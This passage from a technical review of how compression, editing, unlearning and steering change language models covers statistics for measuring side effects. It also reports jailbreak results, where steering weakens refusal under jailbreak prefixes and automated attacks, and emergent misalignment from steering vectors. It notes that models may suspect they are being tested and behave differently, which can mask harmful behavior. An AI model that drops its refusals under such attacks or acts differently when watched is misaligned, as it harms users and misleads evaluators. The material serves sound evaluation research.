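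Gains nearly match losses, even though a model usually has more right answers to lose and a changed answer has more ways to be wrong. Dutta and colleagues attribute this to the model's lower confidence in its wrong answers, which tend to be close calls between two options, so a small disturbance changes them more often. In Llama-2-70B, one form of 4-bit storage changed 5.0% of the right answers on MMLU and 13.2% of the wrong ones.

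Suppose such a model originally answers 60% of questions correctly. It then gets 3.0% of all questions wrong that it had right, and changes its answer on another 5.3% that it had wrong. If a third of those changes are to the correct option, it gains 1.8%. The score falls by only 1.2 points, although 4.8% of the questions switched between right and wrong. In practice the gains are usually larger, because the second choice on a close call is right more often than a random option. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) likewise finds that the number of near-ties determines how many decisions change.

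Compression is only an analogy for editing and steering. It disturbs a model somewhat like random noise, while an edit or steering vector pushes the model in a particular direction, so the edit's or vector's gains and losses may balance less well. Still, a score can stay the same after an edit whether no answers flip between right and wrong or hundreds flip in each direction. Flip counts also exclude changes from one wrong answer to another, and including those would raise the MMLU figures in the compression study by 43%.

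A high flip rate doesn't prove damage either. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, reran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the same command and saw 1.3% of scores flip. Different hardware or software raised this to as much as 2.8%. They also compared two compressed versions of the model. One flipped on 8.7% of questions and was as accurate as the original, while the other flipped on 9.0% and lost 0.8 points of accuracy, far more than chance would explain. Testers therefore need to report the two flip counts, $b$ and $c$, separately, because their sum doesn't show whether the model got worse.

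### What multiple choice misses

A model has more opportunities to go wrong when it writes a summary or a piece of advice, which takes hundreds of tokens, than when it answers a four-option question with one token. Dutta and colleagues ran MT-Bench on compressed versions of Llama-2-70B whose MMLU scores were within a point of the original's. The average MT-Bench score fell from 7.43 to 7.06 at 8 bits and 7.02 at 4 bits. When a prompt asked only for books published after 1980, the 4-bit model included one from 1954.

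The MT-Bench scores alone would be weak evidence, since 80 conversations are too few to measure a small change reliably. One compressed version of Llama-2-13B gained 0.35 points, almost as much as the larger model lost, and Dutta and colleagues attribute such gains to noise in the judge. Reading the replies side by side was more convincing, though they acknowledge that it was subjective. AlpacaEval allows a larger comparison of the same kind. In the study of open-ended steering, a judge compared the steered and unsteered models' replies to the same instruction, and a win rate below 50% meant that steering had made the replies worse.

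*KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap after editing and unlearning. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, accuracy on MMLU subjects unrelated to the change stayed near 63% after unlearning. Across the paper's tests on open-ended questions, however, models became moderately worse at following instructions. TruthfulQA scores remained stable, so neither MMLU nor TruthfulQA, both familiar benchmarks, would have revealed the problem.

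Some abilities don't appear in the usual suite at all. Many deployed models receive documents from a search system and must decide whether to believe them. Anand tested this on 174 questions about facts that no edit had touched and that the original model answered correctly and confidently. Each question came with a passage $c$, and the test compared the passage's alternative answer with the one the model remembered:

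$$M = \log P(y_{\text{alternative}} \mid q, c) - \log P(y_{\text{remembered}} \mid q, c)$$

A model that distinguishes between cases should have values of $M$ that range from strongly in favor of the passage to strongly against it. The spread of $M$ on outdated passages shrank by 36% after the 1,000 gentle edits that left MMLU at 62.75%. The model's confidence also became a worse predictor of whether it was right. Anand sorted the decisions by confidence and averaged the error rate as less confident ones were added. This average rose by 0.107, compared with 0.005 after random weight changes of the same size.

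The effect carried over to ordinary question answering. When each question came with one correct document, one outdated one and one designed to mislead, accuracy fell from 59% to 47%. Real search results would usually contain fewer contradictions than this deliberately hard mixture. The claim that MMLU scores didn't change also needs some caution. All the MMLU scores in the paper are multiples of 1/400, which suggests that Anand used 400 questions. If so, the standard error of each score is about 2.4 points, and a small loss could have gone unnoticed. However, a loss that small seems unlikely to explain the 12-point drop.

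### Twenty lost answers in MMLU

Local damage can also disappear into a large benchmark. Suppose a model scores 70% on MMLU, and an edit makes it fail 20 questions that it used to get right. The score falls by

$$\frac{20}{14{,}042} \approx 0.14 \text{ points}$$

The score has a standard error of about 0.39 points. If the tester treats the two models' scores as independent, their difference has a standard error of about 0.55 points, nearly four times the loss. Real edits can do far more local damage than this with little effect on a suite's scores, as UltraEdit did in the comparison by Jeong and colleagues.

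The two scores aren't independent, because both models answer the same questions. McNemar's test, which Kübler and colleagues adapt for language models, ignores the questions on which both models are right or both are wrong. If the edit hasn't made the model better or worse, each remaining question is equally likely to be a loss or a gain. The probability of getting 20 losses and no gains by chance is then about one in a million.

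That calculation assumes that no other answers flipped. Kübler and colleagues saw a flip rate of 1.3% between identical runs. At that rate, MMLU would have about 183 harmless flips, roughly half of them losses. The table adds the 20 real failures to those. In the last row, all 20 failures are in one subject with 200 questions.

| Comparison | Losses | Gains | Change in score (points) | Chance of at least this many losses |
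|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of MMLU, no other flips | 20 | 0 | −0.14 | 0.0001% |
| All of MMLU, 1.3% harmless flips | 112 | 91 | −0.15 | 8% |
| One subject, 1.3% harmless flips | 22 | 1 | −10.5 | 0.0003% |

Pairing shrinks the standard error of the difference from 0.55 to about 0.10 points, which is still not quite enough to detect the damage in the whole test. Reporting results by subject makes the damage obvious. Even after multiplying by 57 to allow for the number of subjects, the probability in the last row is only about 0.02%. Kübler and colleagues propose a test for this situation that finds the task with the most lopsided flips and simulates how lopsided the most lopsided task would be by chance.

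Pairing takes almost no extra work. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) scored all its steered models on the same 2,000 MMLU questions and reported the change in accuracy. A paired test would have needed only those same answers. Larger suites make small losses detectable. On about 20,000 questions, Kübler and colleagues found a statistically significant drop of 0.3 points in a compressed 70-billion-parameter model.

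They also recommend removing questions that are unlikely to flip, since these lengthen the evaluation without helping to detect a general decline. This makes sense for compression, which mostly affects answers the model was already unsure of, but it is bad advice for testing edits and unlearning. An edit can overwrite a fact that the original model was sure of. The most alarming result would be a wrong answer to a question that the model had always got right, and this rule would remove those questions.

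Grouping benchmark questions by subject helps only if the damage is concentrated in particular subjects. Editing a fact about one French actress might cause one or two failures each in history, film and geography. Grouping questions by their similarity to the edit target may work better in such cases, but no grouping can reveal damage that the benchmark has no questions about. For example, MMLU has no question about the dose of zelparine. Finding damage that the benchmark misses may require searching for prompts on which the original and edited models disagree.

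## Harmful requests and other safety-relevant prompts

Exam questions and math problems contain almost nothing that a model should refuse, so scores on them can't show whether an intervention has weakened refusal. Testers check this with sets of harmful requests, sent either alone or with a jailbreak added, which is text designed to get past a model's safety training. The two versions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same intervention.

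### Three layers of specificity

Models with safety training sometimes refuse harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, steered four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to refuse fewer of these requests. They then looked for side effects in three layers:

- General specificity covers fluency and unrelated abilities.
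- Control specificity covers behavior close to the target, which here is refusal of plain harmful requests.
- Robust specificity covers the same nearby behavior on unusual inputs, which here are harmful requests with jailbreak text in front.

Researchers had rarely tested anything beyond general specificity. Of the twelve earlier steering papers and benchmarks in Goyal and Daumé's survey, eight tested fluency or general performance. One tested control specificity, another did so in part, and none tested robust specificity.

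To test robust specificity, Goyal and Daumé put each of 25 jailbreak prefixes in front of each of 100 harmful queries, for a total of 2,500 cases. Their safety score is one minus the harmfulness score from Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B with a difference-in-means vector, a common kind computed by subtracting average activations.

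| Layer | Test | Before steering | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Compliance with harmless requests, PHTest | 0.84 | +0.08 |
| Target | Compliance with harmless requests, OR-Bench | 0.43 | +0.15 |
| General | MMLU accuracy | 0.55 | −0.07 |
| General | GSM8K accuracy | 0.45 | +0.05 |
| General | Fluency (perplexity with the sign reversed) | −3.84 | −0.04 |
| Control | Safety on plain harmful requests | 0.97 | −0.04 |
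| Robust | Safety on harmful requests with jailbreak text | 0.55 | −0.28 |

A tester who used only plain harmful requests would probably have approved this vector, but with jailbreak text, safety fell by half, to 0.27. The same method lowered safety under jailbreaks by 15 or 16 points in the other three models. Goyal and Daumé tested five steering methods on each model, and safety under jailbreaks fell in all twenty combinations, by 5 to 30 points. The paper reports some of these losses as drops of 35% to 55%, which are relative to the starting score.

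The results for general and control specificity are less reassuring than they look. Goyal and Daumé report no significant change in MMLU for this vector, but the score fell by 7 points on 500 questions, which is about 2.2 standard errors even if the two scores are treated as independent. If the plain test used the same 100 harmful requests as the jailbreak test, its 95% interval runs from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 2. Goyal and Daumé also chose the steering strength partly by how well the model kept refusing harmful validation requests, so the plain test measures something close to what they tuned the vector to preserve.

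The jailbreak result is much larger than its likely error. The 2,500 cases are not independent, because each prefix appears 100 times. But even if the change varied between prefixes with a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error over 25 prefixes would be only 6 points.

### Why jailbroken requests react more

Goyal and Daumé looked for an explanation in the activations of Qwen2.5-7B. They reduced the last-token activations for harmless, harmful and jailbroken harmful requests to two dimensions, and found that the jailbroken requests were much closer to the harmless ones than the plain harmful requests were. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless-looking requests would then also make it more willing to answer disguised harmful ones. This explanation is plausible, but a two-dimensional plot leaves out most of the information in the activations, and they did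 not test the explanation by moving the activations back.

Part of the difference may also be arithmetic, because the same change in odds moves a score near 97% less than a score near 50%. If the safety score is read as the share of safe replies, Llama-3.1-8B's odds of replying safely to plain requests fell from about 32 to 1 to about 13 to 1, a factor of 2.4. With jailbreak text, they fell from 1.2 to 1 to 0.37 to 1, a factor of 3.3. These factors are fairly similar, but the score fell by 4 points on plain requests and by 28 with jailbreak text.

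Arithmetic can't explain the results for Gemma-2-2B. All five steering methods raised its safety on plain requests by 4 points but lowered it under jailbreaks by 10 to 16 points.

Both explanations give testers a reason to include harmful requests that the original model refuses only some of the time. If it refuses 97% or more of the requests in a set, a moderate weakening of refusal will lower that rate by only a few points, which a small sample can easily miss.

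Training on harmful requests did not prevent the loss of safety under jailbreaks. Goyal and Daumé made each vector twice, once with harmful requests and refusals among the training examples and once without. For difference-in-means on Llama-3.1-8B, safety under jailbreaks fell by 28 points in both cases.

They found a similar pattern in a second experiment, unrelated to refusal, in which they steered models to trust a supplied passage when it contradicted what the models had learned in training. On Llama-3.1-8B, the difference-in-means vector raised accuracy on such questions from 35% to 52% and barely changed accuracy without a passage (49% to 48%). When the passage was about a related but irrelevant fact, accuracy fell from 46% to 25%. A company that steers a model to rely on search results would need to test it with irrelevant passages, because search often returns irrelevant documents.

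### Harmful replies in other steering studies

In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues tested whether a developer's ordinary improvements can weaken refusal. They steered three models, either toward compliance with harmless requests or toward output in JSON, a structured data format, and then sent them the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench. Compliance steering raised the share of harmful replies from Llama-3-8B from 2% to 38.5%. The benefit was much smaller, since this model had refused only 2 of 100 harmless test requests before steering.

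JSON steering has no obvious connection to safety, but it raised Llama-2-7B's rate from 0% to 11.5%. Xiong and colleagues also used automated attacks that revise a request in response to the model's replies. One such attack on Llama-2-7B succeeded on 77% of requests before steering, 88.75% after JSON steering and 95% after compliance steering. Two other attacks also did better after steering, but those tests had only 50 requests each, so a rise from 10% to 20% is just five more successes. A later version of the study found that vectors for truthfulness and reasoning also weakened safety.

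Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, steered models in random directions and tested them on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, which covers ten categories. The models had refused all of these requests before steering. Random steering raised compliance from 0% to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the prompt. Averaged over 1,000 directions, the rate was 4.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and 3.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. At the strength used on Llama, MMLU accuracy fell by less than 1%.

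In the study by Ong and colleagues, random steering changed average behavior scores by only about 0.007 points. The steering strengths may differ, but an average over many behaviors and ordinary prompts could also miss occasional cases where the model stops refusing a harmful request. A small set of harmful requests can miss them too. If 4.6% of requests produce a harmful reply, there is a 39% chance that twenty independent requests will produce none.

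The choice of requests also affects the result. On Llama, the rate ranged from 13% for fraud and deception to 0.1% for economic harm and for sexual content. Steering with interpretable features also gave an overall rate of 4.6%, and one feature for modal verbs such as "can" and "should" led to harmful replies to 35 of the 100 requests. Features that broke refusal on one request usually did not do so on others. A tester therefore can't show that a vector is safe by using one category of request, or rely on a list of known dangerous features.

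Steering can also reduce harmful replies. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* audited vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness on six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Depending on the steering direction, the success rate of jailbreaks rose by as much as 57% or fell by as much as 50%. Changes on plain requests were typically below 15 points.

One vector that made Qwen models more resistant to jailbreaks also sharply increased their refusals of harmless requests. Testers should therefore pair harmful requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous, so a model that refuses everything doesn't look safe.

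### Why the rates differ so much

The table compares harmful replies to plain requests.

| Study | Model | Steering | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goyal and Daumé | Llama-3.1-8B | Fewer refusals of harmless requests | 3% | 7% |
| Xiong and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Compliance | 2% | 38.5% |
| Xiong and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | JSON output | 0% | 11.5% |
| Korznikov and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Random directions | 0% | 4.6% |
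| *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* | Qwen2.5-14B | Self-awareness | 4% | 42% |

The largest disagreement is between the first two rows, even though both interventions were meant to make a model more willing to help. Goyal and Daumé found a small loss on plain requests, while Xiong and colleagues found a severe one. The difference in models may explain some of this, but the steering setup is a likelier reason. Goyal and Daumé took refusal of harmful requests into account when they chose the steering strength and where to intervene. Xiong and colleagues studied vectors learned from harmless data alone and steered throughout the reply.

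The measurements also differ. Goyal and Daumé report 3% harmful replies before steering and Korznikov and colleagues report 0%, although both used Llama-3.1-8B and JailbreakBench. The two studies used different judges, and Korznikov and colleagues counted incoherent replies as safe. Comparisons are even harder under jailbreaks. A fixed list of prefixes gives every model the same test. An automated attack that adapts to each model is closer to what a determined attacker would do, but the original and steered models then receive different prompts, so the result can't be written as an average distance over one reference distribution.

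The last row is an extreme case. Averaged over all the vectors and strengths in the audit, the rate for Qwen2.5-14B on plain requests moved by only 3.3 points. The audit also reports that larger Qwen models react more under jailbreaks, but under one of the two jailbreaks this held only up to 14 billion parameters. The average shift rose from 1.4 points at 3 billion to 13.5 at 7 billion and 20.6 at 14 billion, then fell to 12.7 at 32 billion.

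### Overlap with the refusal direction

The studies also disagree about the cause. A refusal direction is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, and the model's activations tend to move along it when the model refuses. The audit measured the cosine of the angle between each steering vector and this direction. In five of the six models, the cosine explained at least 85% of the variation in how much the vectors changed the success of one jailbreak. The jailbreak was more successful with vectors that pointed against the refusal direction and less successful with those that pointed along it. In the smallest model, the cosine explained only 2% of the variation.

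The researchers then removed the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction. This reduced the effect on jailbreaks by an average of only 15% to 25% in the five larger models. Overlap with the refusal direction may therefore help identify the most damaging vectors without causing most of the damage. The strong correlation is also based on few vectors, since the published p-value for the smallest model implies about nine per model.

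Korznikov and colleagues reject overlap with the refusal direction as the explanation for their results, because the features that led to harmful replies had cosines near zero with that direction. Random directions rarely overlap with it either, since the typical cosine between a random vector and a fixed one in Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096 dimensions is about $1/\sqrt{4096} \approx 0.016$. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that steering instead disrupts the processing by which the model forms a refusal partway through the network.

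These findings are easier to reconcile if refusal depends on several directions. The audit suggests this as one reason why removing a single direction did so little, and also suggests that later parts of the network may recreate the removed component. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* represents refusal, jailbreak and sycophancy behavior by groups of directions instead of single ones, in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Side effects tended to be larger between behaviors whose groups overlapped more. Changing one behavior could also affect a second much more than changing the second affected the first.

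Xiong and colleagues measured the shift in activations directly. In a two-dimensional plot, 60.8% of harmful requests crossed to the harmless side under compliance steering, and 58.2% under JSON steering. But compliance steering caused much more harmful behavior, so the crossing rate is a poor guide to how much refusal is lost. The plotting method also distorts distances between points. A developer can use overlap with the refusal direction to decide which vectors to test first, but vectors with low overlap still need testing.

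### Side effects beyond refusal

Refusal is only one kind of safety-relevant behavior. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, collected 17 datasets in seven areas: harmfulness, bias, hallucination, social behavior, reasoning, honesty and accuracy, and moral and political judgment. They steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B toward a target in one of the first three areas, and measured what happened in the others. If $y_d$ and $y'_d$ are the scores of the original and changed models on dataset $d$, and $N$ is the number of datasets outside the target area, their measure of side effects is

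$$\text{entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{d}(y'_d - y_d)^2}$$

Squaring the differences keeps gains from canceling losses, but the entanglement score still dilutes a change confined to one dataset. If one of 16 datasets changes by 40 points and the rest stay the same, the score is 10 points. The score also counts every change, good or bad, as a side effect.

Social behavior and moral and political judgment changed most, with average entanglement of more than 10% in Llama-3.1-8B and around 5% in the other two models. Reasoning changed by less than 2%, so a developer who checked only reasoning benchmarks would have tested the area least likely to show damage. In social behavior, which includes flattering users and encouraging them to keep chatting, scores fell by as much as 76%.

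The direction of a side effect was hard to predict. Steering against hallucination made Gemma choose more left-leaning answers and Llama more right-leaning ones. One attempt to reduce hallucination in Llama also partly removed refusal and made its answers more biased. This happened even with conditional steering, which is meant to act only on relevant prompts.

Siu and colleagues also provide some evidence for using generic prompts. By default, they rejected candidate vectors that caused too large a KL divergence on Alpaca's everyday instructions. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled, so KL on ordinary prompts can screen out some vectors with large side effects. But the figures in the preceding paragraphs on social behavior and reasoning come from vectors that passed the filter, so a tester still needs safety-relevant prompts afterward.

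Side effects can also spread across many kinds of harmful request. Fine-tuning a model on one narrow harmful task can make it behave badly on unrelated ones, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) found the same effect with steering vectors derived from narrow harmful tasks, such as writing insecure code. Qwen3.5-27B gave almost no harmful answers before steering. With the insecure-code vector, it gave coherent harmful answers in all 16 categories tested, at a higher overall rate than a model fine-tuned on the same task.

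The directions that Korznikov and colleagues tested generalized much less well from one request to another. But those directions were random or represented mostly harmless concepts, whereas Cao and colleagues used vectors trained on harmful examples. The results may not apply to a developer who steers toward a politer tone.

Cao and colleagues counted only harmful answers that were also coherent. As steering grew stronger, the count rose and then fell as the model's output became incoherent. A low rate of harmful replies can therefore come from a safe model or from one that no longer writes coherently. The audit's judge distinguishes these cases by sorting replies into safe, jailbroken and incomprehensible. Every test on harmful requests should report incomprehensible replies separately.

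### Unlearning, editing and refusal

There is much less evidence on refusal after unlearning or knowledge editing. The closest study of unlearning is *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which models that unlearned refusal for one concept also became less aligned in other areas. Alignment tended to worsen more for concepts that were more entangled in the model's representations. Adding a retain set from the affected areas largely restored alignment there, while the model still refused less on the chosen concept. Because the study targeted refusal itself, it doesn't show how removing facts affects refusal.

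*SoSBench* (2025), a set of hazardous questions from six scientific fields, includes a test of models that had unlearned hazardous knowledge with RMU. The rate of harmful answers fell slightly, mainly in biology, and the benefit didn't carry over to other fields. The paper distinguishes between replies that are harmless because the model doesn't know the answer and replies that are harmless because the model knows the answer but refuses to give it. RMU seems to have produced the first kind. One of the models, Zephyr-7B, gave harmful answers to about 90% of the questions before unlearning, so unlearning could have removed very few refusals.

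Suppose a model has unlearned virology and now gives useless answers to dangerous virology questions. Its harmful-answer rate would fall even if unlearning had made it less likely to refuse. To measure refusal, the tester needs harmful requests on other subjects, such as fraud or harassment, which the model still has the knowledge to answer.

*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) warns that unlearning can interfere with a model's robustness, and that combining several safety techniques can compound the loss of performance. These warnings are a good reason to test, but a developer can't tell from them how large the effect on refusal is.

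*On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (2026) studies edits meant to make a model safer. It counts unsafe and repetitive replies as the number of editing steps and the learning rate vary, and plots the trade-off between them. Counting both is sensible because an edited model that only repeats itself would produce few unsafe replies. But safety is again the target of the edits, so the paper doesn't measure collateral effects on safety. The changes in personality and values that Pope and colleagues found after ROME edits don't show whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

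None of these studies takes a model with strong refusal, edits ordinary facts or removes a body of knowledge, and then compares its refusal of unrelated harmful requests with and without jailbreaks. The three-layer test from Goyal and Daumé would work for this almost unchanged. Until someone runs it, a developer can't assume that edits and unlearning weaken refusal less than steering does.

### Other languages, long conversations and agents

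Goyal and Daumé used only English data, and most of the harmful requests in the other steering studies come from English collections. In one example from Korznikov and colleagues, steering Llama with a feature for Portuguese made it answer in Portuguese and comply with a request it had refused. This example doesn't show how a model steered for some other purpose would respond to harmful requests in Portuguese. Yang, Jiang and colleagues did test steered models in four other languages, but they measured fluency and relevance.

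Long conversations also remain largely untested. The automated attacks that Xiong and colleagues used revise one request many times and don't build up a conversation. A steering vector that acts on every token has more opportunities to change a long conversation than a single reply, so the rates from single requests could be too low. They could also be too high if earlier refusals make later ones more likely, and no experiment in these studies distinguishes between the two possibilities.

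Agents use tools and act over many steps, so a harmful outcome may not appear in the text of a reply. An assistant could decline to delete someone's files and then call the tool that deletes them. A classifier that reads only the reply would count this as a refusal. Testers would have to run the original and changed models in a simulated environment, where their actions can do no harm, and record and compare what each model does. None of the studies of refusal described here does this.

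### Ordinary use and recognized tests

One objection to jailbreak tests is that few users ever send a jailbreak. This matters for estimating harm in ordinary use. In the results for Llama-3.1-8B, steering added 4 points to the rate of harmful replies on plain requests and 28 points on jailbroken ones. Let $j$ be the share of harmful requests that contain a jailbreak. Jailbroken requests account for more of the extra harmful replies only if

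$$28j > 4(1-j), \qquad \text{or } j > \tfrac{1}{8}$$

If only one harmful request in a hundred contains a jailbreak, plain requests account for over 90% of the increase. The 4-point change is then the more important of the two figures, and also the less certain. A developer who cares mainly about ordinary use should therefore test many more plain requests, including vague or borderline ones like those real users send.

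The share of jailbreaks in traffic is a poor guide to the risk of deliberate misuse. Attackers choose the jailbreaks that work and can try again after a refusal, so a method that succeeds on the steered model can spread quickly, even if jailbreaks were rare when the developer ran the test. Jailbreaks would also barely affect an average over general traffic. It makes more sense to report plain and jailbroken requests as separate strata, and to add new jailbreaks as they appear, since a model may have learned to resist an old public list.

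Another objection is that models may recognize a test and behave differently in it. Some recent models have stated during evaluations that they suspected they were being tested. Such statements don't prove that the suspicion changed the models' behavior, and a model may refuse an openly harmful request whether or not it suspects a test. But if suspicion does affect behavior, comparing the original and changed models on the same prompts doesn't remove the problem.

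Let $s$ be the share of test prompts on which a model suspects a test, and let $r_{\text{test}}$ and $r_{\text{use}}$ be its rates of harmful replies with and without that suspicion. The tester observes

$$r = s\,r_{\text{test}} + (1-s)\,r_{\text{use}}$$

Suppose $s$ is 96%, and an intervention raises $r_{\text{use}}$ from 1% to 20% but leaves $r_{\text{test}}$ at 1%. The observed rate rises from 1% to only 1.76%. Reliably detecting that difference would take about 3,700 requests per model, and the tester would still underestimate the increase in $r_{\text{use}}$ by a factor of 25.

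The error can also go the other way if the edit changes how often the model suspects a test. Suppose the original and edited models both give harmful replies 1% of the time when they suspect a test and 20% of the time when they don't, but the edit lowers $s$ from 96% to 50%. The observed rate rises from 1.76% to 10.5%, although behavior in real use hasn't changed.

Most of the models in the steering studies are much smaller and older than today's leading models, so test recognition probably had less effect on those results. For newer models, testers can rewrite harmful requests to resemble real conversations, with the typing errors, background details and unfinished thoughts that benchmark prompts usually lack. They can also count how often the model mentions being tested before and after the intervention. This count misses unstated suspicions, but a large change would suggest that the rates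 of harmful replies before and after the intervention are not directly comparable.

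## Searching for prompts where the two models differ

With every reference distribution described so far, the tester chooses the prompts before comparing the models, so damage shows up only where someone thought to look. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) raises the same objection to benchmarks that people write, which can test only for risks that people have already thought of. A tester can instead use the two models to choose the prompts. The goal is then to find a prompt on which they differ as much as possible:

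$$x^* = \arg\max_{x \in V}\; d\big(f(x), f'(x)\big)$$

Here $V$ contains the valid prompts that don't concern the target or its implications. Nobody can try them all, so researchers train a model to write prompts likely to reveal a difference, use a model to describe the differences, compare the two models' internal features, or amplify the difference between their outputs.

### Training a model to find failures

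Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, looked for harmless questions that unlearned models could no longer answer. They say that a question reveals a "knowledge hole" if it meets four conditions:

- The question is valid and well formed.
- The original model answers it well.
- The unlearned model answers it badly.
- The forget set doesn't contain the answer.

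They began with adjacent prompts, which a language model wrote from keywords in the forget set. If the forget set contains instructions for mixing chemicals into a bomb, an adjacent prompt might be about mixing ingredients in cooking. These prompts don't depend on the unlearned model, so they form a fixed reference distribution.

The search starts from the adjacent prompts and from questions based on the retain set. A language model called the policy turns each of these seeds into a new question $x$. The unlearned model gives a reply $y'$, and a judge model scores the pair:

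$$J(x,y') = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x \text{ is invalid} \\ 10 & \text{if } x \text{ is valid and } y' \text{ is gibberish} \\ c(x,y') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The score $c$ runs from 0 to 9 and is higher for worse replies. Reinforcement learning then makes the policy more likely to write questions that score well. A policy trained on $J$ alone could repeat one successful question forever, so the full reward also pays for variety:

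$$R = \mathbb{E}\big[J + \lambda_1 N_{\text{wording}} + \lambda_2 N_{\text{meaning}}\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \lambda_3 H(\pi)$$

The two $N$ terms reward questions with new wording and new meaning. The KL term keeps the policy $\pi$ close to a reference version, and the entropy term $H$ discourages it from settling on a few outputs.

Ko and colleagues kept the questions that scored 10 during training. They used GPT-4o mini to remove invalid questions and those that the forget set could help answer, and removed near-duplicates in a further step. For RMU, this reduced 1,627 questions to 75.

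The table shows how often each unlearned model's reply got the lowest quality score, 1 out of 10. GAKL combines gradient ascent with a KL penalty on the retain set, NPOGD combines NPO with ordinary training on the retain set, and LLMU also trains the model to give irrelevant answers to the forget prompts.

| Method | Adjacent prompts with lowest score | Searched prompts | Original model's average on searched prompts | Searched prompts with lowest score |
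|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAKL | 75.2% | 350 | 6.1 | 89.4% |
| LLMU | 38.5% | 350 | 5.9 | 89.4% |
| NPOGD | 31.7% | 300 | 6.2 | 82.3% |
| RMU | 45.7% | 75 | 7.7 | 98.7% |

The original models never got the lowest score on the adjacent prompts and got it on at most 1% of the searched ones. No method lowered MMLU by more than 2.3 points. In one failure, the GAKL model repeated the word "here" when asked how to tell whether a mushroom is edible. In another, the LLMU model answered a question about disposing of dangerous chemicals with a remark about the history of the word "India".

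The 98.7% is 74 of 75 questions, and Ko and colleagues kept all 75 because the RMU model had already failed them. It therefore measures how reliably the failures recur when someone scores the model again, not how often the model fails in use. The adjacent figures are closer to a failure rate in use because nobody selected those prompts for failure, but they apply only to questions built from forget-set keywords.

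The reward also doesn't depend on the original model's reply, so the search selects for bad answers instead of differences between the two models. The second condition holds only on average, and for three of the four methods that average is about 6 out of 10, a modest standard for a good answer.

The search was nevertheless much more sensitive than the fixed prompts. Partway through LLMU training, when the model still gave harmful replies to 54% of the forget prompts, its average score on adjacent prompts was 7.2, almost the same as the original model's 7.3, but the search found questions on which it averaged only 1.7. By the end of training, the average had fallen to 3.4 on adjacent prompts and 1.1 on the questions found by the search. A tester could use the search to detect early damage, but could hardly use its score to tell a slightly damaged model from a badly damaged one.

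### Repairing the holes and searching again

Ko and colleagues next added 600 of the questions they had found, along with 100 adjacent prompts, to LLMU's retain set. They applied unlearning to the original model again, repeated the search on the resulting model, and did this for three rounds.

| Round | Adjacent prompts with lowest score | Newly found prompts with lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 38.5% | 89.4% |
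| 1 | 8.1% | 87.1% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 94.9% |
| 3 | 27.6% | 91.7% |

The first round only reduced the share of replies scoring below 2 from 90% to 62%, even on the 600 protected questions. Ko and colleagues conclude that repairing some holes creates new ones, and call this an "onion effect".

The evidence for that is weaker than it looks. Each search returns only failures, so the last column would probably stay high even if the repair had removed most of the holes. The newly found questions could also reveal old holes that the first search missed. The adjacent prompts are a better measure of progress, although the retain set included many of them. Their average scores in the table's four rows range from 2.4 to 6.1 with no steady trend, and some of the movement may be chance. When Ko and colleagues repeated LLMU with three random seeds, this time updating all the model's weights, the average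 adjacent score had a standard deviation of about 2 points.

They also tried fine-tuning the unlearned model directly on the questions they had found, using a KL penalty to pull it back toward the original model. A new search then produced the lowest score on only 15% of its prompts, but the fine-tuning achieved this largely by undoing the unlearning, as harmful replies returned on 90% of the forget prompts.

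### Describing differences and testing them blind

The method of Pope and colleagues, described earlier, searches for hypotheses describing how the two models differ, rather than for individual prompts. A language model writes each hypothesis from about 20 pairs of replies to one group of prompts. To test the hypothesis, a language model reads a single new, unlabeled reply and scores from 0 to 100 which of the two models it fits better.

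If the hypothesis is useful, replies from the two models should receive different scores. Pope and colleagues measure this with the AUC, the probability that the scores put a random reply from each model in the right order:

$$\text{AUC} = P(s > s') + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s = s')$$

Guessing gives 0.5. Hypotheses pass or fail by a statistical test, with a correction meant to keep false ones to about 5% of those that pass. Testing one hypothesis costs about $0.09, so testing one for each of the study's 200 groups would cost about $18.

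After ten ROME edits to Llama-3-8B, the method found much more than the usual personality test did. That test compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the first token of an answer, and the edits barely changed them. But in longer replies, the edited model often drifted toward politics in Belarus, Albania and the USSR, and tended to describe entertainers as political figures. One of the edits concerned Tirana, the capital of Albania, so the drift probably came from the edits. The edited model was also more likely to justify harm or deception.

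A tester should treat the last result as a lead to investigate. A hypothesis can pass because one part of it helps tell the models apart, even if another part is wrong. The claim about harm comes from a language model's summary of the hypotheses, and Pope and colleagues did not test that summary separately. The differences were also modest. The hypotheses that passed on personality prompts had an average AUC of 0.63, so on average their scores put more than a third of reply pairs in the wrong order.

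The method's findings still depend on the prompts. For the model that had unlearned Harry Potter, nearly all the differences appeared in the mostly biographical continuations. None appeared with the personality prompts, and on questions about popular misconceptions, less than one hypothesis in 15 passed on average.

### Comparing internal features

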